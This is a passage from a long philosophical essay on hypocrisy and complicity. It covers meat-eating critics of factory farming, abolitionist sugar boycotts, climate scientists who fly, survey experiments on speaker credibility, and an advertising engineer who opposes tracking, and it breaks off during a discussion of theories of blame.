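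In *Against Inefficacy Objections* (2018), the economist Steven McMullen and the philosopher Matthew Halteman agree that slack exists, but reply that a shopper has nothing like an opinion poll. Even if she knows that her supermarket throws meat away, she doesn't know how close it is to changing its order. They also think Budolfson looks at the wrong farmers. Most farmers absorb a small fall in price and carry on, but competition keeps some of them close to quitting, and those are the ones who respond. The average American chicken grower in their figures raises 329,000 birds a year, or about 900 a day. If the smallest change a distributor can make is to delay one delivery by a day, a shopper has about a 1 in 900 chance of triggering a change of about 900 birds. Unlike a vote, an unsold chicken also counts later, because it stays in stock and affects the next order.

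Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022), in *Counting Your Chickens*, accept that Budolfson has refuted the simple argument but reach nearly the same conclusion from market data. Economists have estimated that if Americans bought a million more chickens, farms would raise about 760,000 more. (The number is below a million because prices would rise and other people would buy less.) The average effect is therefore 0.76 per chicken bought, so if the first purchase had almost no expected effect, some later purchase would need to have a far larger one. But a million extra chickens spread over a week comes to fewer than three per supermarket, and it would be strange if a few sales in Arizona made a purchase in Ohio matter far more.

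Their second argument doesn't need that assumption. Production may jump only at a few widely separated points, as it does for Richard, but nobody knows total demand precisely enough to rule out that the country is near one of them. They calculate that even if we were 95% certain that demand would fall between 9.58 and 9.62 billion chickens a year, buying one chicken would lead to at least 0.68 more chickens being produced in expectation.

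They also explain why slack matters less than it seems. One imaginary shop orders exactly what it expects to sell, and another orders that amount plus a thousand birds to throw away. The second is far more wasteful, but each sale changes the next order by the same amount in both. If messages between shops and farms often got lost, they would get lost for a million purchases as well as for one, but the market data don't show this.

 

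These replies are more convincing than the objection, at least for ordinary shoppers. An employee who knows her own shop's ordering policy might be in the same position as Richard's customer, but few people have that kind of knowledge. Barrett and Raskoff (2023), however, in *Ethical Veganism and Free Riding*, judge the attempts to show that individual vegans make a difference "unsuccessful or at best inconclusive". If Isaacs and colleagues are right, someone who buys a chicken every week adds roughly 35 to 40 birds a year to the farms she condemns. But if she sincerely believes Budolfson, her shopping is not evidence that she doubts her own criticism.

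### Complicity without making a difference

Budolfson points out an awkward consequence of judging purchases only by their effects. Suppose farms deliberately raised more animals and wasted more meat, so that no single purchase could make a difference. A utilitarian would then have to say that buying the meat was unobjectionable, even though the farms had become crueller. Philosophers who find this implausible have looked for a kind of complicity that doesn't require making a difference.

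Driver (2014), in *Featured Philosop-her*, imagines Rebecca, who hates sweatshops but buys a sweatshop blouse from a huge retailer because she believes, correctly, that the retailer won't respond to one sale. Driver thinks Rebecca is still complicit but has trouble saying why, since Rebecca cares about the workers and doesn't intend to take part in harming them. Driver tentatively suggests that people must consider how others could reasonably interpret their actions, as well as what they themselves mean by them. According to a review of *The Moral Complexities of Eating Meat*, a collection of essays, Driver argues there that buying and eating meat typically means taking part in a wrongful system and shows a bad attitude towards it. The claim about attitude fits an indifferent shopper better than it fits Rebecca or a meat-eating campaigner who spends her weekends protesting against the farms.

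In *Consumer Complicity in Factory Farming*, Adrienne Martin (2014) notes that people contribute to factory farming in many ways that seem innocent. A vegetarian adds to a steakhouse's profits by ordering the bean stew there, or by splitting the bill with friends who eat meat. Someone who buys a factory-farmed chicken also joins the group of consumers whose purchases signal demand for such chickens, and Martin thinks she shares in that group's complicity. This probably requires that she knows, or ought to know, what her purchase signals. A critic of factory farming who buys the chicken meets this condition, so on Martin's account she has less of an excuse than a shopper who has never thought about it.

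Katz (2023), in *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, doubts that shoppers form the kind of group whose members could share responsibility. A woman buying a dress seldom thinks about the other customers. Katz argues that an act can contribute to a result without making a difference to it. If ten thousand strangers each hit a man with a stone at the same moment, and ten stones would have killed him, no single throw was necessary, but it would be odd to say that nobody helped to kill him. A purchase can contribute to a company's wrongdoing in the same way. Katz admits that the contribution may be tiny, and concludes that this kind of complicity doesn't show that buying from such companies is usually wrong, all things considered.

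The size of the contribution is also a reply to the philosopher Ted Warfield, who observed that paying a phone bill supports factory farms too, because the phone company's employees buy chicken. McMullen and Halteman estimate that $100 spent on a phone bill adds about 1.6 cents to spending on meat and eggs. Everyone in a modern economy contributes to factory farming to that extent, so people who accuse a particular critic must have a larger contribution in mind, such as spending the $100 on chicken.

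Barrett and Raskoff think the better complaint is free riding, which brings back the argument from fair play. Vegans give something up in a joint effort to reduce animal suffering, and a person who wants that result but leaves the work to them takes advantage of them. This objection applies more naturally to the critic of meat than to a shopper who doesn't care about animals. Schwarz (2025), in *The inefficacy objection and new ethical veganism*, suggests a milder conclusion, that being vegan is morally good but may not be obligatory. If so, a critic who eats meat fails to do something admirable, which is hardly a serious fault.

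### What ethics professors eat

If studying the arguments against meat were enough to change people's diets, moral philosophers should eat less meat than other professors. In 2014 the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust published a survey of American professors that tested this. They asked ethicists, other philosophers and professors in other departments to rate various kinds of conduct on a nine-point scale from very morally bad to very morally good. One item was regularly eating the meat of mammals, such as beef or pork. Elsewhere in the questionnaire, they asked whether respondents had eaten any such meat at their last evening meal.

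| Group | Respondents | Rated regularly eating mammals as bad | Ate mammal meat at last evening meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethicists | 198 | 60% | 37% |
| Other philosophers | 208 | 45% | 33% |
| Other professors | 167 | 19% | 45% |

Ethicists were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to condemn eating mammals, but only slightly less likely to have just done it. The ethicists' figures alone don't prove that many ethicists eat what they condemn, although people tend to read them that way. The 40% who didn't condemn it could have eaten all the meat. The comparison with professors outside philosophy is stronger evidence. Even if none of those professors who condemned eating meat had eaten it, only just over half of those who didn't condemn it would have. If ethicists who didn't condemn it ate it at the same rate, they would account for only about 22 percentage points of the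 37% of ethicists who had eaten it. The rest would be people who had condemned it.

That is a rough calculation from a modest sample, and some of these people may have been consistent, since they had condemned eating mammals regularly and a single dinner need not be part of a habit. Many may also have thought that eating mammals regularly was only slightly bad. Schwitzgebel's explanation is that most people aim to be about as good as their peers, so a philosopher who becomes convinced that eating meat is wrong still eats it when their peers do.

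The survey partly supports Caplan's suspicion that people only half believe doctrines they don't live by, but later studies found that moral arguments do affect what people eat. When Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey in German-speaking countries, vegetarianism was the one issue on which ethicists both held stricter views and reported better behaviour. In 2020 Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Singer described an experiment in which some students discussed the ethics of eating meat and others discussed charitable giving. Afterwards 43% of the first group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the second. Campus receipts showed that the share of the first group's meals containing meat fell from 52% to 45%, while the second group's stayed at 52%. Beliefs about meat seem to have a limited effect on conduct, so a critic who eats meat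 may well be sincere.

Being consistent can also put an audience off. The psychologists Julia Minson and Benoît Monin asked meat-eaters in 2012 to write down words they associated with vegetarians, and 47% wrote something negative. The more they expected vegetarians to feel morally superior, the more negative their words were. In a second study, participants who imagined how vegetarians would judge them before rating vegetarians gave lower ratings than those who did the rating first. This is a problem for Singer's claim about persuasion. A campaigner who gives up meat can answer the charge of hypocrisy, but he may also make his audience feel accused before he speaks. However, Minson and Monin measured how much people liked vegetarians, and people sometimes follow advice from those they find irritating.

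### Slave-grown sugar and cotton

Opponents of slavery argued about the same questions for more than half a century. In 1791 William Fox published a pamphlet urging the British to give up West Indian sugar and rum. He calculated that if a family using five pounds of sugar a week abstained for twenty-one months, it would prevent the enslavement or murder of one person. Norcross and Kagan later applied this average-effect reasoning to chickens, and it has the same weakness here, since one family's sugar was a tiny part of what any planter sold. The abolitionist Thomas Clarkson estimated that 300,000 people joined the boycott. Many were women, who could not vote and had few other ways to act against slavery.

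The case for abstaining rested on complicity as well as arithmetic. Elizabeth Heyrick, an English Quaker, wrote in 1824 that the planter was like a thief and the British consumer like the receiver of stolen goods. In the United States, Quakers and other abolitionists opened "free produce" shops that sold only goods made by free workers. They hoped to avoid taking part in slavery themselves, to deprive slaveholders of income and to prove that free labour could compete. The shops had trouble getting supplies, and their cotton tended to be expensive and poor in quality.

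William Lloyd Garrison, who edited the antislavery newspaper *The Liberator*, at first supported free produce but had turned against it by the late 1840s. He argued that slave-grown goods were so mixed up with the world's trade, manufacturing and credit that nobody could avoid them, and that it was unjust to treat every consumer as guilty. He also thought the search for untainted cloth wasted effort that abolitionists needed for the main struggle, and he suspected some people used abstaining as an excuse for doing nothing else.

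The first argument was much stronger for cotton than for sugar. A household could stop sweetening its tea, but paper was made largely from rags, many of them cotton, so a strict abstainer could hardly have printed an antislavery newspaper. Meat is like sugar in this respect. Garrison's other two arguments also apply to meat, and Singer partly agrees with the last one, since he says he doesn't advocate a passive vegetarianism that does nothing else for animals. Slavery ended through legislation in the British Empire and through war and a constitutional amendment in the United States. Hardly anyone now thinks Garrison's case against slavery was weaker because he stopped boycotting cotton.

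### Diet and policy

Some utilitarians who eat meat make a similar argument about their own diets. They admit that buying meat is unjustified but call it a small mistake compared with neglecting more effective ways to help animals, such as funding campaigns against cages or research into substitutes. Singer conceded in 1980 that people with a talent for publicity and lobbying may do more through politics than by changing what they eat. The difference in scale can easily support this view, since eating a chicken a week adds up to a few dozen birds a year, while a successful campaign against a large egg producer can affect millions of hens.

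Animal welfare laws also need the support of people who eat meat. In 2018 about 63% of California's voters approved Proposition 12, which banned the sale of eggs, pork and veal from animals kept in very small spaces. Vegetarians are a small minority, so most of those voters must have been meat-eaters, and many had presumably been buying the cheaper eggs that the measure banned. A movement that accepted help only from people with consistent diets would have lost that vote badly.

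This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a meat-eater can't care about animals or shouldn't campaign for them. Someone who gives a tenth of her salary to such campaigns has given better evidence of sincerity than a vegetarian who does nothing else. But it doesn't explain why she buys chicken, because giving up meat would rarely interfere with her campaigning. Lentils cost no more than chicken, and eating them leaves her just as much time to lobby. She might say that her willpower is limited and that she would rather use it for giving. That is possible, though Cohen's answer to Nagel suggests that a standing order to a charity doesn't take much willpower.

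She also can't say that she is waiting for a law that binds everybody, as the editor with unpaid interns could, because a person who stops buying chicken on her own gives up only the chicken. If she thinks buying it is wrong but still buys it, the most likely explanation is moral weakness. She can admit that and keep campaigning for the law, but she will find it harder to tell the person next to her at lunch to order something else.

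## The climate scientist who flies

Singer thought that nobody could convincingly ask other people to join a boycott without joining it himself. Whether he was right depends on how audiences react. Much of the evidence concerns climate scientists, who tell people to burn less fuel but often fly to the places where they give this advice.

Most climate scientists who fly would give up more by staying at home than a shopper gives up by buying lentils. The climate scientist Kim Cobb made a spreadsheet of her flights and found that they had added more than 73,000 pounds (about 33 tonnes) of carbon to the air. She planned to fly only once in 2020, to a large scientific meeting in Chile. Katharine Hayhoe, an atmospheric scientist at Texas Tech, was flying about once a month at the time, often to talk to climate doubters among evangelical Christians. Scientists at the start of their careers have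 less choice. One of them told Inside Climate News, in *Climate Scientists’ Personal Carbon Footprints Come Under Scrutiny*, that researchers like her need to present their work at conferences to improve their chances of tenure. Corinne Le Quéré of the University of East Anglia, who was senior enough to miss some events, offered to speak by video instead, but organisers frequently turned her down.

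### The speaker's energy bill

In 2016 Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber published two online surveys of about 3,000 Americans. They found that people are more likely to follow a climate scientist's advice on saving energy if the scientist has a small carbon footprint (Indiana University, *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible*, 2016). Participants read a researcher's advice to fly less, use less energy at home and take public transport, along with details of how the researcher lived. Frequent flying made the researcher less credible, but high energy use at home reduced credibility more. The team suggested that many people excuse flying because they think a researcher's job requires it. If so, audiences make at least a rough allowance for how hard it would be for the researcher to stop flying.

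Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019), in *Climate change communicators’ carbon footprints affect their audience’s policy support*, then asked whether a speaker's footprint also affects support for new laws. They recruited 3,646 Americans, better educated and more liberal than the country as a whole, through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. All the participants read about a talk by a leading climate researcher, who gave the same advice as before and recommended one of six policies, such as a carbon tax or more nuclear power. An audience member then asked him how much energy he used at home. Half the participants read that he had a modest home, a low bill, a green electricity supplier and efficient appliances. The other half read that he had a large home and a high bill, and hadn't yet changed his supplier or his appliances.

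On a scale from −1 to +1, the thrifty researcher scored +0.51 for credibility and the wasteful one +0.07. When he was wasteful, support for the policy he recommended was about 0.2 points lower on a five-point scale. But for renewable energy, which nearly everyone liked anyway, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

The credibility score probably exaggerates how much trust he lost. It combines answers to six statements, including one that the researcher's behaviour is consistent with his advice. Anyone who has just read about his energy bill will disagree with that statement, whatever they think of his science. A participant who went from strong agreement to strong disagreement on this statement alone would lower the score by 0.33, three quarters of the gap between the two researchers' scores.

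The figures for behaviour are also easy to misread. Attari and colleagues estimated that 32% of people with the lowest possible opinion of the researcher would intend to save energy at home, compared with 92% of those with the highest. But his energy bill moved the average opinion less than a quarter of the way along that scale. Drawing the type of curve they fitted through those two figures gives roughly 72% of people intending to save energy when the researcher is wasteful and 84% when he is thrifty. Attributing even this twelve-point gap to his energy use assumes that trust in him caused the intention, but people who already wanted to save energy may have been readier to trust him.

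The same problem affects the most striking result on policy. Of the 34 participants who trusted the researcher least after he recommended a carbon tax, 26 opposed it, and of the 81 who trusted him most, 69 supported it. Participants gave their opinion of the tax before they rated the researcher, so some may have marked him down because they disliked the tax. The difference of 0.2 points, a real but fairly small effect on people's support for a law, is more reliable because each person read a randomly assigned version of the story.

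### Reforming, and being too good

In a second experiment with 1,772 people, Attari and colleagues tested whether a speaker can regain credibility by changing his behavior. After the talk, some participants learned that the researcher regularly flew around the world to give lectures. Others learned that he used to do so but now flew to only two a year and gave the rest by video, or that he had stopped flying altogether. There were similar stories about his house. Researchers who had reformed, even partly, were about as credible as those in the earlier surveys who had small footprints. Todd expected a reformed person's reputation to recover more slowly than his right to blame, but these participants forgave the researcher as soon as they read that he had changed. Real audiences might take longer, since they would have to decide whether the change was real.

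Sparkman and Attari (2020), in *Credibility, communication, and climate change*, looked for the opposite danger, that a very virtuous advocate might annoy people as vegetarians annoy some meat-eaters. They analysed answers from 2,204 Americans who had read about Katherine Branner, who recommends a renewable electricity plan that costs about 10% more than the standard one. She is a leading scientist giving a public talk in half the stories and a neighbour in the other half.

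Branner also describes how she lives, in one of three versions. In the wasteful version, she has one of the least efficient homes, eats a lot of meat, and has thought about flying less and buying the plan but has done neither. In the moderate version, she has bought the plan, eats less meat than she used to and avoids flying when she can. In the exemplary version, she has also bought the plan, has one of the most efficient homes, eats no meat or cheese and never flies. Participants rated her credibility on a scale from −1 to +1 and their own interest in the plan on a scale from 1 to 5.

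| Branner's way of life | Credibility as a scientist | Credibility as a neighbour | Interest after hearing the scientist | Interest after hearing the neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasteful | 0.18 | 0.31 | 2.57 | 2.87 |
| Moderate | 0.56 | 0.59 | 3.08 | 3.05 |
| Exemplary | 0.57 | 0.56 | 2.97 | 2.95 |

The exemplary Branner was no more credible than the moderate one, and she aroused slightly less interest in the plan. The difference in interest could easily be chance (p = 0.09), so it is weak evidence that exemplary behavior puts people off. But there is no sign that giving up cheese made her a more effective advocate.

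Interest fell by about half a point when the scientist lived wastefully, and by less than 0.2 when the neighbour did. Sparkman and Attari suggest that people hold experts to a higher standard. Dong and colleagues (2021) found something similar in other settings. People saw a competent person's failure to live up to his words as more deliberate and more self-interested, even when he was competent at something unrelated. This is unfortunate, because experts have the most to tell an audience.

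### Campaigners with and without solar panels

The wasteful Branner had not bought the plan she was recommending, so listeners may have doubted the plan as well as her. *Credibility-Enhancing Displays Promote the Provision of Non-Normative Public Goods* (Kraft-Todd, Bollinger and colleagues, 2018) explains such doubts with the example of a wild mushroom. A man who eats the mushroom is much more convincing than one who only says it is safe, because eating it would be foolish if he didn't believe it was safe. The paper calls an act like this a credibility-enhancing display.

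They tested the idea on Solarize CT, a campaign that sold household solar panels in Connecticut between 2012 and 2015. Each town had a volunteer "Solar Ambassador", typically a local official, who encouraged residents to sign up. About a third of the ambassadors bought panels through the campaign themselves. A near-final draft of the paper, which covers 56 towns, reports that the ambassadors who bought panels this way recruited 38% more residents than the others. After allowing for the type and timing of each town's campaign, the difference was about 19 installations per town, with a margin of error from 4 to 34.

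This comparison alone doesn't show that the ambassadors' panels persuaded anyone. Enthusiastic ambassadors might have been more likely both to buy panels and to knock on doors, and a good local installer would have attracted ambassadors and residents alike. Kraft-Todd and colleagues therefore looked only at differences in ambassadors' buying that came from their roofs. Some houses are too shaded for solar panels or have the wrong sort of roof, which should have nothing to do with how keen the owner is. With this method, the estimate rose to about 27 installations per town, with a margin of error from 10 to 45.

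That deals with the problem of enthusiasm fairly well, but it doesn't show why the panels helped. An ambassador who has panels can show them to the neighbours, tell them what his bill is now and say whether the installers turned up on time. He gained this experience by having a suitable roof and buying the panels, so the method cannot separate the value of his experience from the value of his example.

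Three online experiments came closer to an explanation. In the first, 200 people read the same appeal from an ambassador who either had or had not bought solar panels. They rated their own likelihood of buying panels at 5.06 out of 7 if he had and 3.97 if he had not. In the second, 399 people also imagined overhearing the ambassador say in private what he thought of solar power. They rated their likelihood of buying at 4.89 if he believed in it but had no panels, and at 2.46 if he had panels but thought solar power brought no benefit. The third experiment found a smaller effect for four other unusual habits, such as replacing a lawn with more sustainable plants.

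So participants cared mainly about what the ambassador believed, and used his conduct as evidence of it when they had no better evidence. This is close to Aikin's interpretation of the boy whose father smokes. The finding also limits what anyone can infer from a climate scientist's conduct. An ambassador knows whether panels are worth the money, which is what his neighbours want to find out. A scientist's flights may show how hard she finds it to stop flying, but they aren't evidence about how strongly carbon dioxide warms the atmosphere.

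### False signals

People also dislike hypocrites who aren't trying to persuade anyone. Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017) argue in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* that condemning an act suggests that one doesn't do it. A hypocrite therefore gets undeserved credit for good behaviour, at the expense of the people he condemns. Jeffers and Schaefer's vegan organisation faces a similar false signal in its job interviews.

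The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* outlines the five experiments. In the first, 619 people read stories about wrongs such as cheating in a chemistry exam or taking drugs to run faster. They thought better of a character who condemned the wrong, but only if they didn't know how she herself behaved. In the second, condemning a wrong improved a character's reputation more than saying outright that she didn't do it. In the third, participants thought less of someone who downloaded music illegally and condemned the practice than of someone who did it and denied it, even though only the second person had lied.

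The fourth experiment separated deception from inconsistency by introducing "honest hypocrites", who condemn something but admit that they sometimes do it. Their words and conduct conflict as much as an ordinary hypocrite's do. Participants judged them no more harshly than people who did the same thing and kept quiet about it. If participants simply disliked inconsistency, they should have disliked honest hypocrites as much as ordinary ones.

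A confession improved people's opinion of the hypocrite only if it corrected the false impression that his condemnation had given. In the fifth experiment, admitting to a different but equally serious wrong did not help him, which suggests that participants don't simply admire anyone who confesses.

The experiments on footprints suggest that admitting to her flights would not be enough to protect a climate scientist's credibility. The researcher with the large house answered the question about his energy bill truthfully, and Branner volunteered that she ate too much meat, yet both lost credibility. The results are consistent because Jordan and her colleagues compared honest hypocrites with people who did the same thing in silence, while Attari and her colleagues compared a wasteful advocate with a thrifty one. Admitting to the flights can stop listeners from feeling deceived, but it doesn't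 give them the reassurance they would get from someone who had stopped flying.

Candour may even hurt a speaker if she relaxes her rule instead of admitting that she broke it. *On Being Honest About Dishonesty* (2023), which covers six studies with 3,545 people, found that those who openly take a flexible moral stance can be penalised more heavily than hypocrites are. The studies were about honesty, and audiences may be more lenient about air travel. Still, a scientist who says that some flights are justified could meet more suspicion than one who condemns flying and regrets her own trips, although the first position is more sensible.

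### Blaming the speaker and abandoning the cause

*Climate hypocrisy attacks are bipartisan, but their psychological impact is unequal* (Niella, Navajas and Deroy, 2025) describes newer experiments that measured what people do as well as what they say. The comparison differed from Attari's in that everyone the participants judged had harmed the environment, but only some had urged others to protect it. In one story, Sofia drives to work every day. In another, she does the same after telling her colleagues to cycle.

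In the larger of their two studies, 706 Americans read invented social media posts about politicians. Participants rated a politician's harmful conduct as less acceptable if he had preached green principles (2.83 on average, compared with 3.49 if he had not). The difference was smaller among people who supported climate policies, and participants were more lenient when the hypocrite came from their own political side. They then divided an imaginary $100 between an environmental charity, a group that denies climate change and a neutral charity, knowing that the researchers would donate real money according to one participant's choice. Reading about hypocrisy had no detectable effect on their donations.

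The earlier surveys found that a large carbon footprint damaged a researcher's credibility both among people who cared about climate change and among people who didn't. Niella and her colleagues found a weaker reaction among supporters, and no sign that it spread from the politician to the cause. These findings are compatible, since someone may forgive a politician for using a private jet, take his advice less seriously, and still give money to the charity. But the donation task didn't test whether people would do what the hypocrite recommended, so it cannot show that hypocrisy is harmless to persuasion.

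Another 2025 paper, *Hypocritical blame is associated with reduced prosocial motivation*, bears on whether the public's suspicion of hypocrites is reasonable. It links judging others more harshly than one's own conduct warrants with weaker motivation to help people. If the link holds, hypocrisy is some evidence about character, but we can infer little from it about a scientist who blames nobody and flies to a conference because her career depends on it.

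### Who gains from the accusation

After the release of *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's film about climate change, news articles attacked him for how much energy his house used. Environmentalists complain that such attacks protect the fossil-fuel industry by shifting discussion from power stations to one man's heating bill. The attacks also penalise people for speaking out. In experiments by Niella and colleagues, people who drove and said nothing about the climate were judged less harshly than people who drove and told the truth about it. By that standard, an oil executive could avoid criticism for flying by never mentioning global warming.

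Listeners may also have their own motives for finding hypocrisy. In *The motivated appeal to hypocrisy*, Pillow, Hale and colleagues (2023) collected 201 stories from students about hypocrites they had known. Most of the stories involved some threat to the writer or someone else, such as rejection, an attempt at control or a blow to self-esteem. In a second study of 237 people, those who felt more threatened by someone were more likely to see that person as a hypocrite and reject their message. The researchers think that accusing someone of hypocrisy helps people dismiss advice they don't want to hear. Their evidence is only correlational, and real hypocrites may be more threatening. Still, the explanation fits a message that asks people to give up their holidays.

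None of this shows that a particular accusation is false. An oil company can profit from making a true accusation, and people on both sides of the climate debate make these accusations. Attari supports climate policy and thinks that scientists, including her and her co-authors, should reduce their footprints. In Resources for the Future's *New Episode of Resources Radio on the Credibility of Climate Communicators*, she disagrees with advocates who say that only policy matters, not individual behaviour.

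Her experiments give scientists a practical reason to fly less, because audiences will listen to them more if they do. They don't show that audiences are right to react this way. Sparkman and Attari mention research showing that attractive speakers are more persuasive, but good looks don't make an argument better. A scientist might sensibly fly less to win over an audience, just as a lawyer wears a suit in court.

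Whether a listener is justified in discounting what the scientist says depends on which part he discounts. The researcher in the 2019 study had published more than 150 papers, and his energy bill was no reason to doubt them. A listener who cannot check the science would do much better to find out whether other climate scientists agree. The bill is somewhat relevant to the researcher's advice to save energy at home, because it may mean that the advice is harder to follow than he admits, or that he thinks the problem is less urgent than he says. It is much less relevant to a carbon tax, which would raise his bill along with everyone else's, but support for the tax fell as well.

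The best case for expecting scientists to fly less is fairness. Someone who asks other people to make a sacrifice should be willing to make it too, even if they would never find out that she hadn't. This applies to a scientist who asks people to give up flying voluntarily. Hayhoe could reply that her flights are different because she uses them to reach people who doubt the science, and a good talk might help the climate more than the flight harms it. That may well be true, but her listeners also have reasons to fly, such as visiting a parent abroad, and she would have to explain why her reason is better.

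The climate scientist could avoid the question of whether flying undermines her case by asking only for a carbon tax that covers aviation fuel, much as the magazine editor campaigns for a law on interns. That defence is weaker if her university buys the tickets.

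## The critic of online advertising who works for an advertising company

Unlike the climate scientist, who burns fuel on the way to her job, an engineer who writes software for an advertising company and thinks targeted advertising is harmful objects to the job itself.

She also does more for the system she criticises than a road user or a shopper does. Anyone can buy a chicken, but the company hired her for skills that most people lack, and she works there about forty hours a week. It pays her well. She could usually earn a living elsewhere, because banks and hospitals need programmers too. Some of her colleagues have less choice, such as those whose right to stay in the country depends on the job. For most software engineers, though, leaving means a smaller salary and a few months of job-hunting.

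She probably objects to the tracking. A website about cars may contain an invisible image from an advertising company's server. When a visitor's browser loads the image, the server gives the browser an identifying number, which the browser sends back whenever it loads that company's images on other sites. The company can then record that the same person looked at cars on one site and flowers on another. When he later opens a news page, the company auctions the space beside the article, and car dealers bid more for it because he has looked at cars. The company typically learns the full address of every page that contains its images, so its records may also cover what he reads about debt or illness.

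### Three engineers

Jeff Kaufman worked on display advertising at Google and gave half his pay to charity. When people asked how he could do such work, he answered in *Value of Working in Ads?* that advertisements pay for most websites and that a web of subscriptions would be much worse. Elsewhere he pointed out that a $220 yearly newspaper subscription is a far heavier burden on someone who earns $10,000 than on someone who earns $100,000. He found the data collection a bit creepy but preferred it to more obtrusive advertisements. He later worked on a method that keeps people's interests in their own browsers, so that advertisers can reach people who like cars without learning what else they read.

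Kaufman may be wrong about advertising. Readers told him about search ads for clinics that preyed on addicts, and elderly people who got malware by clicking on ads. He replied that he knew little about search advertising and that scammers had used phone books too. But the suspect-position argument doesn't apply to him, because he wasn't attacking the business he worked in. The obvious suspicion is that his salary helped him think well of it. Vardi, in *I Was Wrong about the Ethics Crisis*, quotes the novelist Upton Sinclair on how hard it is to explain something to someone who is paid not to understand it.

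Now imagine Ruth, who works in the same building. She fully understands the tracking and thinks it wrongs the people it follows. She keeps her job and campaigns at weekends for a law against it. Digiday's *Why people in ad tech are conflicted about what they do* mentions a similar proposal, a bill in the US Congress that would have banned all but the broadest kinds of targeting. The article also covers a straw poll in which people in the trade disagreed sharply about its core practices. The pollster asked his own Twitter followers, so the poll can't show how common Ruth's doubts are, let alone how many people with such doubts campaign as she does.

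Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI on Monday 9 February 2026. She had been a researcher there for two years and had helped to shape how the company built and priced its models, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic, says that OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT on the same day, showing them to adults on the free version and the cheapest paid plan. Hitzig does not think advertising is wrong in itself, since models are expensive to run. But people had told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs, and she saw a serious risk that advertisers would use this to manipulate them. She didn't trust OpenAI to keep its promises about it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*.

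The objection applies only to Ruth, because Kaufman doesn't condemn the system and Hitzig no longer works for it. Hitzig's resignation is good evidence that she is sincere, since few people would give up a job at OpenAI for a belief they didn't hold. But it isn't evidence that the advertisements will manipulate anyone, and it doesn't undo whatever she contributed in her two years there. A colleague who agreed with her that advertising is acceptable under strict rules, but trusted the company more, could reasonably have stayed to help write those rules.

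Her worry about advertising is older than ChatGPT. In 1998 Sergey Brin and Larry Page, then graduate students at Stanford, warned in a paper on their prototype search engine, Google, that search engines funded by advertising would favour advertisers over users. When they searched their prototype for "cellular phone", the top result was a study of the dangers of phoning while driving. They thought a search engine that sold phone advertisements would have trouble justifying that result to its advertisers. Two years later Google started selling advertisements beside its search results.

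Brin and Page may have changed their minds in those two years and decided that clearly labelled advertisements would not corrupt the results, so they were not necessarily hypocrites. Their warning was about the incentives of any search engine funded by advertising, and anyone can test it by looking at how Google's results pages have changed. If they were right, their own change of business model is an example of how hard those incentives are to resist.

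### Taking part and making a difference

Ruth could say that her company has thousands of engineers and would track people just as well without her. The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz developed a theory of complicity for groups in which every member can say this. Hardly any of the airmen who firebombed Dresden made much difference to the firestorm, but Kutz (2000), in *Complicitous Accountability*, holds each of them accountable for it because each intended to take part in the raid.

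In *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, Pauer-Studer quotes Kutz's Complicity Principle, under which people are responsible for a group's wrongs if they intentionally take part in them, however little difference they make. This conflicts with the ordinary beliefs that people are responsible only for harm they made a difference to and only for events they could control. Kutz bases responsibility on the shared goal instead. If I buy the wine and you buy the cheese for a picnic, each of us can say that we had a picnic, though neither of us made it alone.

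Two of Kutz's examples resemble Ruth's case. In one, an engineer designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them are used to make land mines. In the other, Miriam, who leans towards pacifism, works in a university laboratory on technology that the Defense Department pays for and will probably use in weapons. Miriam says that she only works in the lab. Kutz answers that her work there makes sense only as part of the larger project, and that she could not sincerely think of the two separately.

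Pauer-Studer objects that some people keep them apart easily because they are very good at deceiving themselves. She would ask whether Miriam's description of her job is coherent, given the aims and rules of the institution she works for. A basketball player can commit a foul, but he can't reject the rules of basketball and still be a basketball player. Similarly, an engineer whose task is to match advertisements to people's browsing can privately dislike tracking, but she can't do her job properly without trying to make the tracking work. This approach improves on Kutz's because it doesn't reward self-deception. It also explains why the company's payroll clerk is in a better position than Ruth, since running a payroll is the same job whatever the company sells.

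Against Kutz, the Oxford legal philosopher John Gardner (2007) argues in *Complicity and Causality* that nobody can be an accomplice without contributing causally to the wrong. Unlike the main wrongdoer, the accomplice contributes through what somebody else does. But Gardner counts quite small contributions. If I lend a burglar a crowbar and he uses it, I have helped him, even if he would have got in without it.

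Kutz's counterexample is a New Zealand case. A man called Larkin overheard people at a party talking about robbing a liquor shop, and he stood watch outside without telling them. The appeal court found that he had arrived after the burglary was over. Kutz thinks Larkin would have been an accomplice if he had arrived in time, even though he never shouted a warning and the burglars did not know he was there.

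For an engineer, the disagreement matters when her work is never used. Suppose she spends a year on a tracking feature that the company cancels before launch. On Kutz's theory, she took part in the company's project, so she shares responsibility for the tracking it does. On Gardner's, she tried to contribute and failed, which may still be wrong but isn't complicity. If the company had released the feature, the two theories would agree. Ruth has worked there for years, so some of her code must be in use. If tracking is wrong, she is complicit in it on both theories, and unlike Miriam, she admits it.

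### How much blame

Kutz treats participation as a threshold. Someone who crosses it has to answer for the wrong, but this doesn't settle how much blame she deserves. Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin tried to measure that. Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, make blame for an act of complicity depend on four factors: how bad the main wrong is, how responsible the accomplice is for contributing to it, how much she contributes, and how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of the book, gives the arithmetic as

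blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose).

The critic is responsible only if she acts voluntarily and knows, or should know, that she is contributing and that what she contributes to is wrong. If any of these conditions is entirely missing, she bears no responsibility and no blame. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint, for example, is complicit but blameless. The size of the critic's contribution depends on factors such as how central it is, how close it is to the harm, whether she can reverse it, and whether she helped plan the wrongdoing.

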